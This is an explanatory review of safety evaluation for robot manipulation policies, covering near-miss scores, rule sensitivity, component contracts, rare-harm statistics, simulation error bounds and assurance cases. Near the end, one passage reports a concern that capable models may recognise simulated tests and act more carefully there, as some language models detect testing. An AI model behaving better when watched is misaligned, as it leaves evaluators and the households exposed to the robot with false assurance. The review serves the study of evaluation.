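### Near misses and combined scores

Two safe successes can differ in how close they came to an accident. *ForesightSafety-VLA*, which has 66 scenarios in the RoboTwin simulator, adds a warning zone just inside each limit. A robot in this zone has broken no rule, but it accumulates a penalty at every step, and the penalty grows as the robot nears the limit. A separate measure, risk exposure time, is the number of steps the robot spends in the warning zone or beyond the limit.

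Suppose the cup robot has to stay at least 5 centimetres away from a hot kettle, and the warning zone extends to 10 centimetres. It passes the kettle at 6 centimetres for 20 of its 100 steps. If the cost of a step is the share of the warning zone that the robot has crossed, each of those steps has a cost of 4/5, or 0.8, and the total cost C is 20 × 0.8 = 16.

The benchmark combines success, safety and near misses in a single "safety-adjusted success rate". An unsafe rollout or a failure scores 0. A safe success over T steps scores

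exp(−λC/T),

where λ sets how heavily near misses count. With λ at 1, as in the benchmark's experiments, the rollout past the kettle scores exp(−0.16), or 0.85. If the robot had kept 11 centimetres away, it would have scored 1. The benchmark averages these scores over all rollouts.

Robots that behave very differently can get the same combined score. A robot that succeeds safely in 80% of rollouts but always passes the kettle at 6 centimetres scores 68%, and so does one that keeps well clear but succeeds safely in only 68%. The score also doesn't reflect what happens in failures. Two robots that each succeed safely in 70% of rollouts with no near misses both score 70%, even if one fails by standing still and the other by knocking over the kettle. *ForesightSafety-VLA* uses the combined score only as a secondary summary and relies mainly on the four outcomes, the cost and the exposure time.

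In its experiments, even the strongest policy sometimes completed tasks unsafely, and weaker policies failed more dangerously. Changes to the scene layout and camera images worsened safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did. Robustness tests such as LIBERO-Plus cannot measure these effects on safety because they don't record violations.

### How much depends on the rules

The percentages in these studies depend heavily on the limits chosen. Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with different limits. The table shows the average share of successes that contained a violation.

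| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force below 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Contact force below 200 N (standard) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Contact force below 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Force, movement, tilt and torque limits all relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The 200-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, where it applies to robots pressing against people, but these scenes contain no people. A force of 200 newtons is about the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase, which most kitchen counters can bear easily. A much smaller force could break a wine glass. The limit is a reasonable convention for comparing policies, but exceeding it doesn't mean anything would have broken.

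Changing the safety limits affects the policies' rankings less than their percentage scores, though the top places can change. After moderate changes to the limits, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original. Some of those changes affected no scores, because no policy came near the torque limit. Among comparisons where at least one score changed, the correlation was 0.75. When Fan and colleagues raised the force limit to 500 newtons, a different policy became the safest in all five task groups. A difference of one or two points in safety between leading policies therefore means little.

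The force measurements are also uncertain because the simulator calculates contact once per time step and can misjudge the peak of a brief impact. On the tabletop tasks, the typical excess force lasted a single control step, or 50 milliseconds. When Fan and colleagues counted only force violations that lasted at least two steps, the number of force violations fell by 64% on tabletops and 30% in kitchens. With this change, the fifteen most successful tabletop policies still broke a rule in 10% to 22% of rollouts, and 26% to 46% of kitchen successes were still unsafe.

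Some rules may forbid contact that a task needs. On 26 of the 58 tasks that Fan and colleagues could analyse, every policy had some unsafe successes. On four tasks, every policy broke a rule in more than half of its successes. These included pressing a microwave's start button and the drawer-to-counter task, where every success was unsafe. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only tasks for which they had confirmed a safe solution.

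Studies that use different safety rules also report different violation rates in similar kitchens. Huang and colleagues found violations in 29% to 42% of each policy's rollouts, while Fan and colleagues found them in 47% to 59%. The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap, but the rules differ too. Huang and colleagues ignore brief contacts, and they count contamination, which Fan and colleagues don't measure.

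Human checks suggest that the software applies its rules correctly. When people judged 240 videos from SafeStage, they agreed with about 96% of the violations the software reported, and the software caught about 99% of the violations people saw. Huang and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings of people operating the robots, and reviewers confirmed all 81 violations it reported. The reviewers checked only 19 cases that the monitor had passed, too few to show how often it misses a violation. None of these checks tested whether breaking a rule leads to harm.

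The only evidence on whether robots also complete tasks unsafely outside a simulator comes from a small test on a real robot. Fan and colleagues recorded an inexpensive SO-101 arm and labelled the videos for two of their eight kinds of requirement. Of 26 successful rollouts, 4 (15%) were unsafe, but with so few rollouts the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. The test shows that unsafe success also occurs on real robots, but not how common it is.

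## What separate tests of parts and properties cannot establish

An evaluator can count safe successes only by running a whole robot through a whole task. Engineers more often test one part, such as a detector, or one property, such as robustness to glare, because these tests are quicker and a bad result is easier to trace. They must then infer how the whole robot will behave, and that inference can be wrong even when every separate result is correct. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this "non-compositionality" and attributes it to parts whose assumptions, interfaces or constraints don't fit together.

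### A proven planner and a 99.9% detector

Suppose there is a mathematical proof that the cup robot's planner will never let the arm touch anyone, as long as the robot's estimate of each person's position is always within 10 centimetres of the truth. The detector that supplies the estimates met this limit in 99.9% of camera frames. Both results are correct, but the proof requires the estimates to meet the limit in every frame, so it doesn't cover a robot with this detector.

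The danger from the other 0.1% of frames depends on when they occur. At ten frames a second, the detector gets 36 frames wrong an hour. If they occur at random, nearly all are isolated, and a good frame corrects the error a tenth of a second later. If they come in runs of 36, the robot has the wrong position for 3.6 seconds about once an hour. Runs are more realistic, because glare, steam or a person crouching behind a chair looks much the same from one frame to the next. The table assumes that the arm moves at half a metre per second.

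| | Scattered misses | Misses in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frames within 10 cm | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Usual length of an error | 0.1 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Distance the arm can move in that time | 5 cm | 180 cm |
| Hours in which every frame is good | Almost none | 37% |

The last row shows a problem with relying on the proof. The proof's condition holds for a full hour much more often with the more dangerous detector, because that detector's bad frames fall in fewer hours.

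A better proof would use a condition the detector can meet, such as "never more than three bad frames in a row". The arm can move 15 centimetres in three frames, so the planner would have to keep it that much farther from people. A detector whose bad frames are scattered would produce four in a row about once in 28 million hours, while one whose bad frames come in runs would do so about once an hour. To tell the two detectors apart, a tester has to record how long each error lasts, but has little reason to do so when testing a detector on its own.

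### Contracts between parts

Engineers can prevent some of these mismatches with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a part needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for checking systems with learned parts, defines a contract as a pair of logical formulas (A, G), where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. A recorded run satisfies the contract if

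A ⇒ G,

which means that either the assumption is false or the guarantee is true.

The cup robot might have three contracts. The detector assumes a well-lit kitchen and guarantees no more than three bad frames in a row. The planner assumes that limit holds and guarantees a path that avoids people. The motor controller assumes the path stays below a certain speed and guarantees that the arm follows it to within a centimetre. Engineers can check each part separately, then check that each guarantee covers the next part's assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because a faithful model of the complete system is generally too complex to build and verify.

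A part can satisfy its contract without doing anything useful, since A ⇒ G is true whenever A is false. With the original condition on every frame and scattered misses, the planner would satisfy its contract in nearly every hour even if it drove the arm into people. An engineer therefore also needs to know how often the assumption fails:

P(contact) ≤ P(A fails) + P(A holds but G fails).

If the planner's proof is correct and nothing else breaks, the last term is zero. The chance of contact under the three-frame condition is then at most about 1 in 28 million per hour if misses are scattered. If misses come in runs, the assumption fails in 63% of hours, so the bound is too high to be useful. The real chance of contact would be much lower than 63%, because the arm is rarely near anyone when a run begins, but the contract can't establish how much lower.

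Contracts can also contain probabilities. *Pacti* (2023) analyses a self-driving car whose detector has to distinguish a pedestrian on a crosswalk from another object or an empty road. The controller's contract converts the detector's success rates into the probability that the car meets its safety rules, so engineers can work backwards from a safety target to the rates they need. Suppose the car stops for 99.95% of the pedestrians it recognises and 50% of those it doesn't. To stop for 99.9% of all pedestrians, it has to recognise about 99.9% of them.

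That figure has to apply to whole approaches to the crosswalk, not single frames, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

### Where contracts break with learned parts

One part's guarantee can match another part's assumption numerically even when the two refer to different quantities. Suppose the detector reports the centre of a person's torso to within 10 centimetres, and the planner treats this position as the nearest point of the body. The detector's guarantee appears to satisfy the planner's assumption, but the robot's arm can still hit an outstretched hand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the general point that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between parts don't preserve the meaning on which the contracts depend.

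Learned parts add another difficulty because nobody has a specification for them. An engineer can write down what a motor controller should do, but not which patterns of pixels count as a person. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts" to address this. The engineer replaces the real perception module with a simpler model, such as "the estimate is within 10 centimetres in daylight and within 25 at dusk". The simpler model must allow every estimate the real module could produce under the stated conditions, and the robot must stay within its safe set when it uses that model. Earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing.

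The safety proof then covers only the simpler model. The researchers test whether the real module conforms to that model by comparing inputs and outputs. If nobody tested the module in a steamy kitchen, the proof does not establish safety there.

An engineer can also start from the controller and work out what it needs from perception. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Established tools can check the controller and the aircraft's motion, but the camera and neural network are hard to analyse precisely. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) notes that the weakest assumption sufficient for safety ignores the actual perception component, so it may require more than any available detector can deliver. A perception contract may instead describe the detector correctly but be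 too loose to show that the robot is safe.

A single guarantee can also hide large differences between situations. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a learned component a separate contract for each situation and then combines them. If a detector meets its limit 99.99% of the time in daylight and 99% at dusk, and the robot works at dusk 10% of the time, the combined figure is 99.89%. In a home where the robot works at dusk half the time, the combined figure falls to 99.5%, although the detector hasn't changed. In principle, the detector's contract could provide evidence for the planner's assumption, but *CUBICS* has so far covered only individual components and leaves combining several to future work.

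### A profile of separate scores

Separate scores for properties have a similar weakness. Success and safety rates only bound how often a robot succeeds safely, and the bounds get wider as evaluators add properties. If a robot meets each of five requirements in 90% of rollouts, it could meet all five in anywhere from 50% to 90% of them. These bounds apply only if all the figures come from the same rollouts.

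RoboTrust, an online benchmark, shows how little such a profile can establish. It tested 19 multimodal language models, which process both images and text, on 12 embodied tasks in five dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already used five dimensions for multimodal models in general. RoboTrust's developers report no positive correlation between trustworthiness and capability. If they are right, models don't become more trustworthy just by becoming more capable.

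The published evidence is too weak to establish that. Scores on the three safety tasks rise in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests only about ten test items per task. A model that passes five of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Even if scores were measured perfectly, an observed correlation of zero among 19 models would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about +0.45, and noisy scores make a real correlation harder to detect.

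The project page doesn't give the capability scores or the size of the correlation. Its citation entry still has the placeholder title "Your Paper Title Here", and no accompanying paper seems to be available. The page is also inconsistent on one safety task, where it lists a score of 10% for Gemini 2.5 but an average of zero for all models.

The page reports that when the developers added prompts for seven of the models, the average score on that task rose by 56 percentage points, while on another safety task it rose by only 3. A single safety score would hide this difference, which suggests that some models can avoid a hazard when prompted but don't look for one otherwise.

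Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory for robot safety, warn that models that identify a risk in the abstract have failed to act safely in concrete situations. A high score on a written safety test is therefore weak evidence of how safely a robot will handle a hot cup. They also consider the relationship between task competence and safety competence poorly understood, and cite a benchmark on which safety-focused reasoning made agents safer but much less capable.

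### How much testing each claim needs

A thousand trials are enough to measure a success rate fairly precisely. If the cup robot succeeds in 97% of them, the standard error is

√(0.97 × 0.03/1,000) ≈ 0.0054,

so the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point either way. If each delivery takes three minutes, one robot can finish the test in 50 hours.

Showing that the robot rarely hurts anyone takes far longer. If harm occurs at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To rule out a rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%, which gives

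T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the robot harms someone less than once per million hours, its manufacturer needs about three million hours of testing without harm. If nobody got hurt in the 50-hour test, it would only rule out rates above 0.06 per hour, 60,000 times the target.

A single harmful event raises the requirement.

| Harmful events during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one per million |
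|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

Even a robot that meets the target will often fail the test. A robot that harms someone once every two million hours on average, which is half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without harming anyone. To have a 75% chance of passing, it has to be about ten times safer than the target.

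A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would take 18 months to accumulate three million hours, and their owners' families would be exposed to the risk during that time. Updates make this harder. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that a developer has to verify the system again after every update, because a single update can change its behaviour significantly. They know of no effective solution in practical use. With monthly updates, the fleet would collect only about 167,000 hours on each version.

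Some targets are much easier to test. He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Showing that a robot meets it takes about 30,000 items without a failure. An arm that picks 500 items an hour could do this in 60 hours. But a threshold set for dropped parcels can't be used for injuries such as burns to children.

### What simulation and near misses add

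Simulated robots can run millions of hours without hurting anyone. The difficulty is that the simulated robot and kitchen differ from the real ones, so a low simulated harm rate may understate the real risk. He and colleagues deal with this by adding an allowance for each source of error. They show that the real harm rate is below a target θ if

simulated rate + E_s + E_r + E_e < θ.

E_s is the statistical error from running a limited number of simulations. E_r is the error from differences between the real and simulated robots, and E_e is the error from differences between the real and simulated environments.

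Suppose the target is one harm per million hours, and engineers have somehow established that E_r is 0.3 and E_e is 0.6. All rates in the table are per million hours, and E_s is large enough to give 95% confidence.

| Simulated hours | Harmful events | Simulated rate | E_s | E_r + E_e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| 100 million | 20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
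| Unlimited | – | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Running more simulations can't bring the total below 1, so the engineers would need a more accurate simulator or a safer robot. If the total is above the target, this method can't show that the robot is safe enough, but the robot may still be safe enough.

He and colleagues also propose dividing scenarios into two groups. Formal methods prove that the robot causes no harm in the well-understood group, and simulation estimates the risk in the rest. If the proof covers 99% of scenarios, a million simulated hours in the remaining 1% count as much as 100 million hours overall. This reduces the statistical error but, according to their derivation, leaves E_r and E_e unchanged. Proving that the robot causes no harm in any scenario would remove the need for sampling, but they consider that impractical for complex robots because verification time can grow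 exponentially with the size of the model.

Measuring E_r and E_e is the hard part. To check directly that a simulator's error is below 0.3 harms per million hours, engineers would need millions of hours of real operation, which the simulator was meant to avoid. He and his colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as measuring how perception and control differ between simulation and reality, but acknowledge that the calculation remains difficult. Their article sets out a research programme and doesn't certify a robot.

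Alt and colleagues also warn that capable robot models may learn to recognise simulated scenes, just as some language models can tell when someone is testing them. If robot models behaved more carefully in simulation, the tests would underestimate the danger. This is still a prediction for robots, and Alt and colleagues have an interest in the argument because they are founding a laboratory to test real ones.

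Near misses provide real data faster than injuries because they are much more common. Suppose that in 10,000 deliveries the cup robot's arm comes within 30 centimetres of a person 1,000 times, within 20 centimetres 100 times and within 10 centimetres 10 times. The count falls by a factor of ten for every 10 centimetres closer. If the pattern continues, the arm will touch someone about once in 10,000 deliveries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, offers more careful ways to do this calculation. For cars, He and colleagues describe measuring closeness by the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, where a value below zero means a crash.

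They warn that real data often don't meet the theory's assumptions. One problem for robots is that near misses and collisions can have different causes. A robot that keeps a good distance from everyone it detects but occasionally fails to detect someone may have very few near misses before it hits a person.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a particular system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the main claim should specify the hardware and software versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. For the cup robot, the main claim might be that version 3, with its standard gripper, harms someone less than once per million hours when carrying cups in well-lit homes. Smaller claims support the main one.

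| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner avoids people if the detector never produces more than three bad frames in a row. | Formal proof | The real arm moves differently from the one in the proof. |
| The detector almost always meets that condition. | Statistical test on recorded video | Customers' kitchens differ from the recordings. |
| The arm stops quickly when it touches something. | Physical tests | The testers never tried a full teapot or worn brakes. |
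| The other claims haven't missed an important hazard. | Records from robots in use | The robots have worked few hours, or owners don't report incidents. |

The detector's test has to support the exact condition that the planner needs, so writing the claims side by side exposes the mismatch between the planner and the 99.9% detector. The argument also has to identify shared assumptions. If the detector's test and the simulator both use the same 50 kitchens, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they used different ones, much as two cameras that fog up together give less protection than two that fail independently.

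An assurance case can't make up for missing evidence. The last claim in the table is usually the weakest, because a lack of recorded harm can reflect limited use, careful owners or luck. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to believe its own argument, so someone independent should look for flaws in it.

The framework's levels, T0 to T5, describe how strong a claim the evidence supports.

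| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim yet, however impressive the demonstrations |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within strict physical limits and under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to step in |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including recovery from specified problems, possibly with timely human help |
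| T4 | Several tasks in a validated setting, including foreseeable failures that the robot handles without immediate help |
| T5 | A claim that remains justified as models, tasks and conditions change under controlled procedures |

The level depends on five dimensions: capability, safety, engineering safeguards, evidence and management during use. It can't be higher than the level of the weakest safety-critical dimension, so a high success rate can't make up for poor brakes, as it could if the dimensions were averaged. A robot with a very general model may therefore be at T1, while a simple factory arm reaches T4 for one well-tested job. A robot can also drop a level if its evidence goes out of date.

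These levels are a research proposal, not a standard or a certification scheme. Two careful assessors could place the same robot at different levels until future standards for each field set thresholds.

### What tests of a single property can support

Separate tests are still necessary. If the cup robot spills tea in 5% of deliveries, separate tests of position error and grip force can show whether to replace the camera, retrain the policy or change the gripper, which a test of the whole robot doesn't show. They are also easy to run and repeat, since a computer can run a detector on a million recorded images without moving an arm, and engineers can reuse the same images after every update.

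Scores on separate abilities can also predict task performance. *Robobench* (2025) scored 18 multimodal models on five dimensions of embodied reasoning and found that these scores correlated with how well vision-language-action models (VLAs) performed manipulation tasks. It also sorts the models' failures by type, which helps developers decide what to fix. These results concern task performance and don't show that better scores lead to fewer injuries.

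Regulators need tests that different laboratories can repeat with the same result. Before a robot goes on sale, an inspector can measure how long its arm takes to stop or check the failure rate of a gate switch, but nobody can measure a harm rate as low as one per million hours. So limits on individual properties are often the only requirements a regulator can enforce before sale. Contracts and assurance cases need the same measurements as evidence.

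A good result from a separate test supports a claim only about that part or property under the tested conditions. To support a broader claim, the tester has to measure what the rest of the robot depends on, such as the longest run of bad frames. A bad result can be more decisive. If a detector misses crawling toddlers in 30 of 100 recorded scenes and nothing else on the robot protects them, the manufacturer doesn't need three million hours of deliveries to know it shouldn't sell the robot to families with toddlers.
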